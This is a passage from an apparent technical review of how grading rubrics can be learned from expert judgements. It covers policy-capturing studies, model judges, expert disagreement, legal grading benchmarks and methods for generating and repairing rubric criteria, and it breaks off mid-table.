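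### Formulas that beat the judges

Despite these gaps, psychologists have been inferring experts' rules from their judgements for decades, often successfully, through a practice called policy capturing. An expert judges many cases described by the same set of measurements, and a statistical method finds the weights on those measurements that best reproduce the judgements. Researchers often describe the results with Egon Brunswik's lens model, which *Determinants of linear judgment* explains. The model relates the measurements, or cues, both to the expert's judgement and to the truth, such as whether a job candidate will succeed. Comparing the two relationships shows where the expert's weights differ from the ones that would predict best.

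Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used this approach on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, which consisted of 11 scores each, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. These formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists did, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28, and 86% of them were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

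A formula that copies a person can beat that person because people are inconsistent. A tired or bored psychologist may give the same profile a different rating on another day. These random errors have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only lower accuracy. Fitting one set of weights to many ratings averages most of them out. But the formula also discards any judgement that isn't a weighted sum, such as recognising that a particular combination of scores is dangerous. Goldberg separates the two effects with the lens model equation:

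r(judge) = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

r(formula) = G · Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's judgements, and G is how closely these two sums agree. C is how closely the rest of the psychologist's judgement tracks what the best sum misses. On average, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77, G was 0.68 and C was 0.08. The formula gains G · Rₑ · (1 − Rₛ), or about 0.072, by dropping the psychologist's inconsistency. It loses the whole term with C, about 0.046, by dropping the useful judgement beyond the weighted sum. The net gain of 0.026 matches Goldberg's figure of 0.028 apart from rounding.

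Experts can also outperform their formulas. In one sample of 181 patients, where C was 0.19, the psychologists achieved a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for their formulas. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than a typical formula, with a correlation of 0.35. Averaging also reduces random error but keeps some of the judgement that a weighted sum loses. However, it requires every expert to judge every case, which a department with one experienced supervisor can't arrange.

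### Good predictions from the wrong weights

Goldberg's formulas may not have captured the psychologists' expertise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by replacing the learned weights with random ones but keeping their signs, so that a cue that should raise the prediction still raised it. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five datasets, the first of which is Goldberg's.

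| Prediction | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

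Formulas with random weights did about as well as those with the judges' own weights, and formulas with equal weights did better. Much of the formulas' advantage therefore came from adding up sensible cues consistently. Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the features they had coded did.

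This suggests that a learned rubric's criteria are more trustworthy than its weights. Suppose one rubric counts scope twice as much as sources, and another does the reverse. If the scope and sources scores have the same spread and are uncorrelated, the rubrics' totals still have a correlation of 0.80. The department could barely tell the rubrics apart using ordinary proposals, however many it collected. It would need proposals that score well on one criterion and poorly on the other.

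A model that copies a judge also copies the judge's mistakes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* describes a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn and largely agreed with one another. A formula for a typical expert reproduced their ratings closely but was only weakly related to the actual yield, partly because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Those errors can be seen once the corn is harvested. The closest equivalent for thesis proposals would be whether students finished good theses on time, but few departments connect those records to the supervisor's comments.

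The researchers in these studies mostly supplied the cues as numbers. A model reading margin comments has to find the cues first, and someone has to decide how to score a comment like "be realistic" before a regression can include it. The older evidence therefore supports the regression step much better than the step of finding and scoring the cues.

### Learning a hidden judge's taste in poetry

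A recent experiment let a model look for the cues itself and choose its own test cases. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) at Fulcrum Research asked AI agents to earn high scores from a judge whose rubric they couldn't see. The researchers wrote five poetry rubrics in the spirit of different poets, including Milton. Each agent wrote instructions for a small model, Haiku 4.5, which composed poems on set topics. The judge, Opus 4.6, scored each poem against the hidden rubric and returned only the score, which used up one label from a fixed budget. At the end, the agent submitted its best instructions, and the researchers tested them on new topics.

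They put the results on a common scale:

normalised score = (S − blind) / (visible − blind)

S is the agent's average score, "blind" is the average without guidance, and "visible" is the average when the instructions come from a policy that can see the rubric. A result of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as if it could see the rubric.

Scores generally rose as the label budget grew. In one run against the Milton judge, the hardest of the five, Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 91% of the gap. It first tried broad styles, with contemporary free verse averaging 3.0 and high Romantic verse 4.1. It then compared high- and low-scoring poems, added features that seemed to help, and later ran counter-tests that brought the average as low as 3.4. Its final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics. It used 478 of its 1,000 labels, most of them in batches of 10 to 20 poems.

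Larger label budgets didn't always help. With small budgets, Fable 5 did better than the other agents, but it stopped improving at the largest budget and ended up around the level of Opus 4.6. The agents also tended to leave part of their budget unused. A plateau in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the rubric can't be learned.

The supervisor's department has other reasons to be cautious about these results. The hidden rubrics give partial credit for each feature, so each one the agent discovers raises the score a little. The judge is a model applying a written list, and it can score hundreds of poems without tiring. Writing high-scoring poems is also easier than recovering the rubric, since the agent can include ten features when the judge rewards only six. The department can still use the strategy of forming a hypothesis, changing one thing and checking the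 score. A margin comment probably contains more information than a bare score, so the supervisor might need to answer far fewer than 478 questions.

### Testing a learned rubric

Before the department relies on a learned rubric, it should test the rubric on proposals that differ from those used to learn it. If most of the old proposals describe software projects, the department could hold back all the interview studies for testing instead of a random sample, because rubrics that agree on software projects may well disagree on interview studies. If the rubric fails to predict the supervisor's judgements of the interview studies, it may have picked up an accidental feature of software proposals, or the supervisor may judge interview studies differently.

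Minimal pairs, which are passages that differ in only one feature, can show which features matter. The department can have a model write several rubrics that fit the folder about equally well, then look for passages on which the rubrics disagree. It can edit those passages one feature at a time and ask the supervisor about each version, ideally mixed in with ordinary passages so that the purpose isn't obvious. This uses the supervisor's time only where the answer would change the rubric, but it can't reveal a feature that none of the rubrics contains.

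The supervisor should also see the rubric. For each criterion, the department can show the comments behind it and a new passage that it would flag, and ask whether the supervisor agrees. The new passage matters because people readily accept plausible reasons that had no influence on their judgement. A supervisor who agrees with "the tone is neutral" may change their mind when the rule flags a sentence they like. Their endorsement also settles whether a pattern in the comments is a standard or a bad habit, which predictions can't do.

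Researchers can use a known rubric to test a learning method, as Yoshida and colleagues did in most of their tasks. A harder test would include a case like the twenty red lines, in which two faults always occur together but only one is in the rubric. A good method should identify the ambiguity and request a passage with only one of the faults.

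## Can one set of criteria serve every context and every expert?

A rubric learned from software projects can fail on interview studies because the supervisor judges the two by different standards. Sometimes a standard even reverses. For example, the thesis committee wants precise technical terms, but the hospital managers who must approve the interviews can't follow them. A preference that changes or reverses with the audience, genre, field or purpose of the work is called context-dependent.

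### Jargon for two audiences

Imagine a folder with equal numbers of four kinds of text. A 1 means yes or good, and a 0 means no or bad.

| Text | Jargon | Specialist readers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical summary for the committee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical summary for the hospital | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain summary for the committee | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain summary for the hospital | 0 | 0 | 1 |

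The texts with jargon have an average quality of 0.5, and so do the texts without it. Jargon therefore has zero correlation with quality. The audience has zero correlation with quality too, so anyone who checked the two features one at a time would discard both.

Jargon can make a text better for specialists and worse for other readers. A rubric that adds a weight a for jargon, a weight b for specialist readers and a constant c can't capture this. The two good texts, with jargon for specialists and without it for other readers, score a + b + c and c. The two bad texts score a + c and b + c. Both pairs total a + b + 2c, so no choice of weights can put both good texts above both bad ones.

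When the department compares two drafts for the same readers, b adds the same amount to both, so only the weight on jargon matters. A rubric that rewards jargon always picks the better draft for the committee but the worse one for the hospital. If nine in ten texts in the folder are for the committee, this rubric gets 90% of comparisons right, and it will also score well on a held-out test with the same mixture. The department would notice the problem only if it measured accuracy separately for each audience.

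One solution is a conditional criterion, such as "uses technical terms if the readers are specialists, and plain words otherwise". In numbers, this means adding a feature that is 1 only when a text has both jargon and specialist readers:

quality = 1 − jargon − specialist + 2 × (jargon × specialist)

This gives the right answer for all four texts. A weighted sum works here once the list contains the right criterion. A shorter version, "the vocabulary suits the readers", also works if the model judge has information about who the readers are and which words they understand.

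The other solution is to write a new rubric for each task, as the query-specific methods do. The committee's rubric rewards technical terms and the hospital's rewards plain words, so neither needs a condition about the reader. But the model that writes these rubrics still needs a rule for matching wording to readers, and the supervisor can't easily check a rule that is inside the model.

The number of possible contexts also grows quickly as conditions are added. The supervisor's view of jargon might depend on the audience, on whether the text is a first draft, and on whether the student is writing in a second language. Three yes-or-no features make eight contexts, and k features make up to 2ᵏ. With ten features there are 1,024 contexts, or about nine for each of the 118 thesis comments that Yoshida and colleagues used for learning. Most combinations probably make no difference, but the learner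 has to find out which ones do. A sensible approach is to start with unconditional criteria and add a condition only where a criterion predicts the expert's judgments well for one group of texts but predicts the opposite of them for another.

### A theorem about fixed rubrics

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a general version of the jargon problem. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe, and a reward that has come to favour lists scores a superficial outline above the argument the student needs. Their method has a language model write criteria for each request before it scores the answers.

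The theorem concerns any finite list of criteria c₁, …, cₙ, each of which assigns a number to every pair of a request and an answer. For any such list, there is a true reward R that varies between cases and satisfies two conditions for all weights αᵢ and constants β:

Corr(R, Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ + β) = 0

min E[(R − Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ − β)²] = Var(R)

The first condition means that no weighted sum of the criteria correlates with the reward. The second means that the best weighted sum predicts the reward no better than always guessing the average reward.

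The proof treats each criterion as a direction in the space of all possible ways to score the cases. A list of n criteria covers at most n dimensions. If the space has more, some direction is at right angles to all the criteria, and a reward that points that way is uncorrelated with every one of them. In the jargon example, subtracting the averages turns the jargon column into (½, ½, −½, −½) and the quality column into (½, −½, −½, ½). The products of their entries add up to ¼ − ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 0, so the two columns are at right angles, and the same is true of the audience and quality columns.

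The example also shows why the theorem requires more kinds of case than the criteria can cover. With only four kinds of text, adding the product of jargon and audience to the list of criteria is enough to represent every possible reward. Real proposals vary so much that they easily meet this condition.

But the theorem proves only that such a reward exists. Gupta and colleagues construct it after seeing the criteria, and it may be something nobody would want, such as a preference for proposals with an even number of words. Missing that preference doesn't make a rubric worse. Only evidence about real experts can show whether their standards often fall outside a good rubric. Gupta and colleagues say they are describing how fixed criteria can fail, not disputing how well those criteria perform in practice. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that fixed rubrics struggle with complex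 rewards, but a simple reward can also escape a rubric, as the one-sentence rule about jargon does.

The theorem also applies beyond rubrics, because a criterion can be any function that produces a number, including a feature inside a neural network. A reward model that adds up thousands of fixed internal features has the same limitation, although so many features probably leave fewer gaps that matter.

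It appears to apply to CARMO as well. Suppose a fixed language model writes a rubric for each request and then scores the answer in a repeatable way. This procedure turns a request and an answer into a number, so it counts as a list with a single criterion, and some reward will be uncorrelated with it. Gupta and colleagues argue that a system can avoid this problem by generating new criteria until some of them match the new reward, but they present this as an informal conjecture. The system would need evidence about the new reward, such as comments from the expert, to detect a match, so writing new criteria from the same knowledge wouldn't be enough.

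### Do fields need their own rubrics?

Academic fields are a practical test of whether one set of criteria can serve every context, because their conventions differ. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 literature surveys, 100 from each of ten disciplines. The physics surveys contain 411 equations on average, and the sociology surveys contain 26. A criterion that demands derivations would suit the physics surveys but make no sense for most of the sociology surveys.

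The researchers learned a rubric for each field from its surveys. They began with eleven general aspects of quality, such as the structure of the outline and the reliability of the citations. A language model worked out what each aspect meant in individual surveys from a field, then merged the results into shared criteria.

To check these rubrics, 23 experts from nine fields compared three versions of the criteria for each aspect: one from their own field, one from another field, and a generic one. They didn't know which was which. They chose their own field's version in 85.3% of 252 answers, the other field's in 12.7%, and the generic one in 2.0%. Random choices would give 33.3% for each. The preference for their own field's version was strongest for outlines, at 94.2%, and weakest for references, at 71.0%, which makes sense because citation standards are similar in most fields.

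The experts clearly recognised their own conventions. But they were asked which rubric best matched their discipline, and a rubric that mentions a field's usual methods and terms is easy to recognise. It might still be no better for scoring surveys.

Another part of the study measured this in computer science. Seven experts compared surveys written by AI systems, and the researchers checked how closely a model judge's ranking of the systems matched the experts'. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

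| What the judge received | Outline | Content | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for one overall mark | −0.13 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| The same, with instructions about the field | 0.69 | −0.21 | 0.37 |
| General aspects | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Field rubric | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Field rubric with learned weights | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from dividing the judgement into aspects, though for outlines, telling the judge about the field worked nearly as well. The field rubric did slightly better than the general aspects on outlines and slightly worse on the other two, but seven experts are too few for any of these differences to mean much. In the other nine fields, the field rubrics with learned weights reached an excellent 0.90 on outlines, but Guo and colleagues compared them with general aspects only in computer science.

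Computer science may also be the field where a field-specific rubric helps least, since it has strongly shaped both language models and general criteria for surveys. A sociology department would have more reason to want its own rubric. Before adopting one, it should check that the rubric predicts its members' choices better than a general list does, because their approval of the wording doesn't show that.

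### Experts who judge the same proposals differently

People within one field also disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The study recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone, then revising their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

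Before the discussions, two researchers who scored the same proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher had revised after discussion and marked as strongly confident.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the reasons for disagreement.

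| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability or novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the disagreements about weights (21%) clearly call for different rubrics. Another 26% come from misreadings or unfamiliarity with the literature, and a rubric that reproduced those judgements would preserve the mistakes. Disagreements that come from different expectations are harder to classify. Two researchers may share the criterion that a method should generalise and disagree only about whether a particular method will.

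The researchers built the benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60%, which is narrowly above chance for so few pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better or worse than chance.

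A written rubric helped some models. Fable 5 scored 46% without the rubric the researchers had used and 60% with it. The rubric included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often judged by this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Hiding information from a judge may be safer than relying on an instruction in the supervisor's rubric to ignore it.

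### How disagreement limits measurable accuracy

A model's score on such a benchmark depends partly on how reliable the labels are. Suppose the researchers share one standard, and each of them applies it correctly with probability a, making mistakes independently. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = ½(1 + √(2A − 1))

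With A = 0.77, a is about 0.87. A model that knew the shared standard perfectly would therefore match about 87% of the labels, because the rest would be the labelling researcher's mistakes. With the original agreement of 53%, the same model would match only 62%. The filtering made it possible to tell good models from bad ones. The ceiling on the filtered pairs may be somewhat above 87%, since the labels come from unusually confident judgements and the scores used to check them often come from less confident ones.

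Filtering also removes the most contested cases, where individual standards would show. A model could do very well on the remaining pairs and still be unable to tell one researcher's preferences from another's.

The calculation would also be wrong if the researchers disagree because they hold different standards. A model given each labeler's identity could then score higher, up to the limit set by that person's own consistency. To test this, the department could ask its supervisors to judge some old proposals again after a few months. If they agree with themselves 90% of the time and with each other 68% of the time, there are real personal differences to learn. If both figures are 68%, a personal rubric would add little. Self-agreement can also fall because criteria change during the judging, so both rounds should use the same proposals in a similar order.

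More time might make the labels better. A reader on LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The timetable allowed 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, which matches that figure. A supervisor who knows a student's project well may be much more consistent than someone reading a stranger's proposal at that speed.

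Even perfectly consistent labels can't show whether the experts are right, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results. Models and human experts design experiments for eight AI research problems, a separate AI system writes the code, and they are scored on how much compute they need to reach a given result. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempts (a multiplier of 2.3, 95% CI 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because running experiments on a given problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, but they do show that poor agreement with experts doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement.

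### A rubric for each person

Yoshida et al. learned their rubric from one reviewer's thesis comments, so it was already personal. A personal rubric can include conventions that the expert's colleagues would reject, but it has to be learned from much less evidence than a shared one.

Models can misuse such evidence. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' past judgements to the rubric, Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. With only 92 pairs, these differences could partly be due to chance. The models' explanations are clearer evidence of misuse, because they often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a researcher seemed to like. This shortcut is unreliable because a researcher who has praised three proposals that use the same technique may like the technique or may have thought the proposals were good for other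 reasons.

Statisticians deal with small personal records through partial pooling, which starts from the group's average and moves towards the individual's record as evidence accumulates. Suppose supervisors across the department object to 40% of the proposals written in the first person. A new supervisor has read four such proposals and objected to three. If the department treats its average as worth six proposals, the estimate for this supervisor is

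(3 + 0.4 × 6) / (4 + 6) = 54%

After 30 objections to 40 proposals, the estimate rises to 70%. The same approach would work for a learned rubric. Everyone would start with the department's criteria, and a personal exception would enter the rubric only after several comments supported it.

### Pooling experts with opposed conventions

Pooling experts' preferences goes wrong when the average describes none of them. Suppose one supervisor always prefers "I interviewed eight nurses" and another always prefers "Eight nurses took part in interviews". If the department mixes equal numbers of their choices without recording who made them, first-person wording is preferred half the time. The criterion then gets a learned weight of zero and disappears from the rubric, although both supervisors care about it.

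When 70% of the choices come from the first supervisor, the Bradley-Terry formula gives first-person writing a lead of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points. One supervisor strongly favors the first person and the other strongly opposes it, but a lead of this size suggests a mild preference. A language model that reads their comments might instead write "use the first person sparingly", which would satisfy neither supervisor.

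Real datasets show the same effect. The neutrality principle that Findeis and colleagues tested matched most of the relevant choices in PRISM but only a minority in Chatbot Arena. In an equal mixture of the relevant pairs from both, it would match about 49% of choices, so a method for finding useful principles would probably drop it.

This is like the jargon example, except that the advice depends on the supervisor instead of the audience. Adding the supervisor's name as a condition solves the problem if the folder records who wrote each comment, but a student with two supervisors would still receive contradictory advice. If the department wants a single convention, its members have to choose one, because the comments show only that they disagree.

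## What is lost when an expert's judgement is broken into a list?

Suppose the department settles its disagreements and writes down one supervisor's standards as nine criteria. The supervisor reads each proposal as a whole and comes away thinking it is good, or competent but dull. A study of lawyers suggests that a list of points can leave out much of such an impression, although less than the study's headline figures imply.

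### Thirty legal tasks, judged in two ways

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 30 tasks from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey, such as revising an indemnity clause to favour the client. Each task came with a rubric that legal experts had written and other legal experts had reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 then did every task at three levels of quality, following instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions at once: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The requested levels defined the true ranking, so it didn't depend on either method of judging.

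The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between two methods, scoring the three versions separately against the rubric for one task and picking the better version in each pair for the next.

| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true order, all lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgements that favoured the better version | 54.2% | 66.9% |
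| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the gap look very large because pooling judgements magnifies small advantages. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If they judge independently, raising each lawyer's accuracy from 54.2% to 66.9% raises the majority's accuracy from about 64% to about 93%. The pooled figures matter for a benchmark with many graders, but the gap of about 13 points in single judgements is more relevant to a department with one supervisor.

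Length may explain much of that gap. The excellent version was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, with the weaker version replaced by one longer than the excellent version. The lawyers' preference for the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, the excellent version would win 57.0% of pairs of equal length. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, although nobody repeated the rubric scoring on the new pairs. Some of the extra length may also reflect quality, since a memo that covers more exceptions has to be longer.

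### Is the problem the list or the score?

The lawyers who used the rubric scored one text at a time, while those who gave a single overall verdict compared texts, so the study changed two things at once. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the explanations. Separating them would take two more groups, one comparing texts with the rubric and one giving each text an overall mark without it.

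*SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, cites an experiment that fills part of this gap. On US law exams, a judge that compared answers using a rubric did about as well as one that used the rubric to score each answer separately, so comparison evidently added little once both judges had the rubric. But grading these exams suits a list unusually well, because exam rubrics mostly award points for the issues a student spots.

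The lawyers' scores on individual criteria suggest that the list was at least part of the problem. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate versions on the same criterion, the two received equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent version got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5%. Of 84 items the researchers examined from five of the rubrics, about 80% matched one of the six dimensions, but most of those concerned completeness, so the lists barely covered judgement or nuance.

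*SoK* objects that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers. It also objects that real answers differ in which issues they cover, whereas these versions improved on everything at once. Yang and colleagues partly answered this by mixing the levels, for example by combining deep analysis with poor precision. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, comparisons still did better, at 58% against 45%.

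### Qualities that get no weight

A weighted sum gives no weight to anything missing from the list. If none of the nine criteria covers whether the research question is interesting, a dull proposal with good sources can get full marks. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model classify the mistakes of a judge that used model-written rubrics. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of the failures, and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid accounted for another 24.1%.

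One way to find a missing criterion is to produce a text that meets all the existing ones and is still disappointing. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates this. One model writes an answer to satisfy the whole rubric, and another, which can't see the rubric, points out what a good answer would still need. The department could do the same by giving the supervisor a proposal that a model has written to satisfy all nine criteria. If the supervisor calls it dull and can explain why, the department can add that reason as a tenth criterion.

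Long lists have the opposite weakness, because they include everything somebody might want, and a good writer would leave some of it out. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the benchmark's own physician-written rubrics. The writers may have been in a hurry, or they may have judged that a worried patient needs three pieces of advice rather than twelve. A list can express some of this restraint, but only if someone notices that it matters, as when Li and colleagues' rubrics penalised material that doesn't belong in a section.

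### Criteria that depend on one another

Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as mutually independent, but the supervisor's criteria overlap. The rubric that Yoshida and colleagues learned has one criterion for research questions that are too broad and another for methods that aren't feasible. A plan to interview a hundred professionals could fail both and lose two points, while a literature review that compares nothing loses one. The supervisor may consider these two faults equally important, in which case the rubric unintentionally gives the first twice the weight of the second.

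Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured how strongly criteria depend on each other. An answer that meets one criterion is more likely to meet others, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Overall quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. The remaining dependence was concentrated in pairs with very similar wording. This double counting therefore comes mostly from careless lists, and a person can fix it by merging near-duplicates.

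Software can do some of this work too. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes recursive rubric decomposition, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes any that are redundant or misaligned. One version also adjusts the weights for correlations between criteria, so that overlapping criteria can't dominate the total score.

Merging duplicates doesn't help when the value of one quality depends on another. A detailed interview schedule is useful only if interviews can answer the research question, but a sum awards its points either way. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, limit the damage by separating hard rules (H) from graded principles (P):

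S = Σᵢ∈H sᵢ + (1 / (101 · |P|)) · Σⱼ∈P sⱼ

A proposal scores 0 or 1 on each hard rule and 0 to 100 on each principle. The average principle score is divided by 101 and added to the number of hard rules met, so principles can never make up for a broken hard rule. A proposal that meets three hard rules and averages 20 on the principles scores 3.20, while one that meets two and has perfect principles scores 2.99. The department could make "the method can answer the question" a hard rule, but then a brilliant proposal that broke only that rule would always lose to a mediocre one that met every hard rule.

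### Good or excellent?

A competent literature review and a superb one both "compare earlier papers", so both score 1 on a yes-or-no criterion. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found that coarse criteria often produce ties because good and bad answers both pass. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, between 52% and 81% of criteria gave the same result for every answer in a group.

Splitting the criterion can help. For example, the supervisor might agree that an excellent review also identifies a disagreement between two papers and explains which is better supported. But each split requires someone to say what makes a review excellent, and at some point the supervisor may be able to recognise excellence but not explain it.

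A finer scale avoids the need for more criteria, but *SoK* reports that it lowers agreement between graders. Liu and Wang found that their judge was less accurate when graded principles decided a comparison than when hard rules did. Even yes-or-no verdicts can be unreliable. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning with no partial credit, four expert planners had an average agreement of only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

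Comparing whole texts avoids this trade-off, because a grader can tell that one review is better than another without defining the steps in between. Guha (2026) uses pairwise preferences to rank legal work in the LegalBench2 benchmark, arguing that quality in law is a matter of degree and that experts may reasonably disagree about it.

### Reading the pattern instead of adding points

Yazdani and colleagues try to get more out of yes-or-no verdicts with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They give each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates better work from worse. Work of quality z meets the criterion with probability

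P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method doesn't add up points. It looks for the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, with a mild pull towards the average.

Suppose three criteria discriminate equally well and have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Proposal A meets the two easier ones and proposal B meets the two harder ones, so each would get two points out of three. With a standard normal prior on z, the method gives A a score of 0.34 and B a score of 0.25. For work of above-average quality, failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a problem than failing a hard one. The supervisor might still prefer B, whose only fault could be a few missing references.

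The benefit so far is small. Yazdani and colleagues used these scores to train three small models. Compared with training on summed points, the share of rubric criteria the models' answers met rose by 1.7 percentage points for one model, fell by 0.2 for another and rose by 0.1 for the third, with one training run in each case. Because this measure uses the same kind of list, it can't show whether the method recovers anything the list left out.

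The method also bases a criterion's importance on how well it predicts overall quality, but an important criterion can predict it poorly. If strong and weak students are equally likely to invent interview data, a criterion against doing so will barely help predict the quality of the rest of the proposal, and the model will give it almost no weight. The department should keep such a criterion as a hard rule.

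### Verdicts that change with the wording

"The research question is narrow enough for a bachelor's thesis" and "The research question is not too broad" seem to mean the same thing, but a judge could fail a borderline proposal on one and pass it on the other. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *SoK* reports that agreement fell when language models elaborated on human-written rubrics, so a longer explanation doesn't necessarily make a criterion clearer. *MA-Bench* reworded five items after its expert study and corrected the direction of thirteen negative ones.

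Asking the same question again won't reveal this problem. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on the same answer and criterion, a verdict differed from the majority only 1.27% of the time. It would be more useful to word each criterion three ways, apply all three versions to old proposals, and add examples wherever the verdicts disagree.

A judge with good criteria can still choose the wrong answer if it has no way to check them. Liu and Wang describe a request for college advice in which the letter p had to appear at least 15 times. Two systems wrote nearly identical criteria. One ran a short program, counted 16 p's in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose correctly. The second system judged by reading the answers and chose the one with 13 every time.

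### When a model writes the list

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who writes the criteria. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, often because the worse answer looked more impressive. In some pairs, it was at least one and a half times as long as the better one. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each request without seeing the answers. They included requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

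Judges using model-written rubrics picked the preferred answer about 58% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues report a "27% accuracy gap" between model-written and human rubrics. If the gap is in percentage points, as is usual when comparing accuracies, judges using human rubrics were right about 85% of the time. If it is a relative increase, they were right about 74% of the time. Either way, much of the loss came from bad lists, since a short list by someone who knew what mattered did far better.

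These pairs suit lists better than the legal tasks did. Many of the requests had several requirements that an answer could miss, whereas the lawyers often had to choose between versions that met the same criteria to different degrees.

Liu and Wang used the same benchmark to check how closely generated criteria match the experts'. Their generator's F1 score, which falls with both missed and extra criteria, was 32.1 out of 100 on chat requests and 46.3 on requests with detailed instructions. The best earlier systems they tested scored 23.6 and 34.9.

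The researchers then trained the generator further, rewarding it when its rubric picked the preferred answer. The match with the experts fell to 27.0 and 38.1, while accuracy on the same requests hardly changed. Some of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and some of the new ones were general qualities, such as accuracy. A department that chose a rubric only for how well it predicted the supervisor's choices could therefore end up with something close to the original half page.

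Evidence from experts can improve the list. Dhole found that an untrained model's rubrics matched physicians' rubrics poorly, but matched them better when the model first saw physicians' rubrics for similar questions.

### Repairing a list with real answers

Rubricon repairs rubrics by testing them on models' answers. A model writes five drafts of a rubric, and the program keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for missing criteria and removes existing ones that weak or evasive answers can satisfy. Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank eight new answers per task and measured how well the ranking correlated with one based on an expert-written rubric.

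| Stage | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Typical first draft | 0.359 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 |
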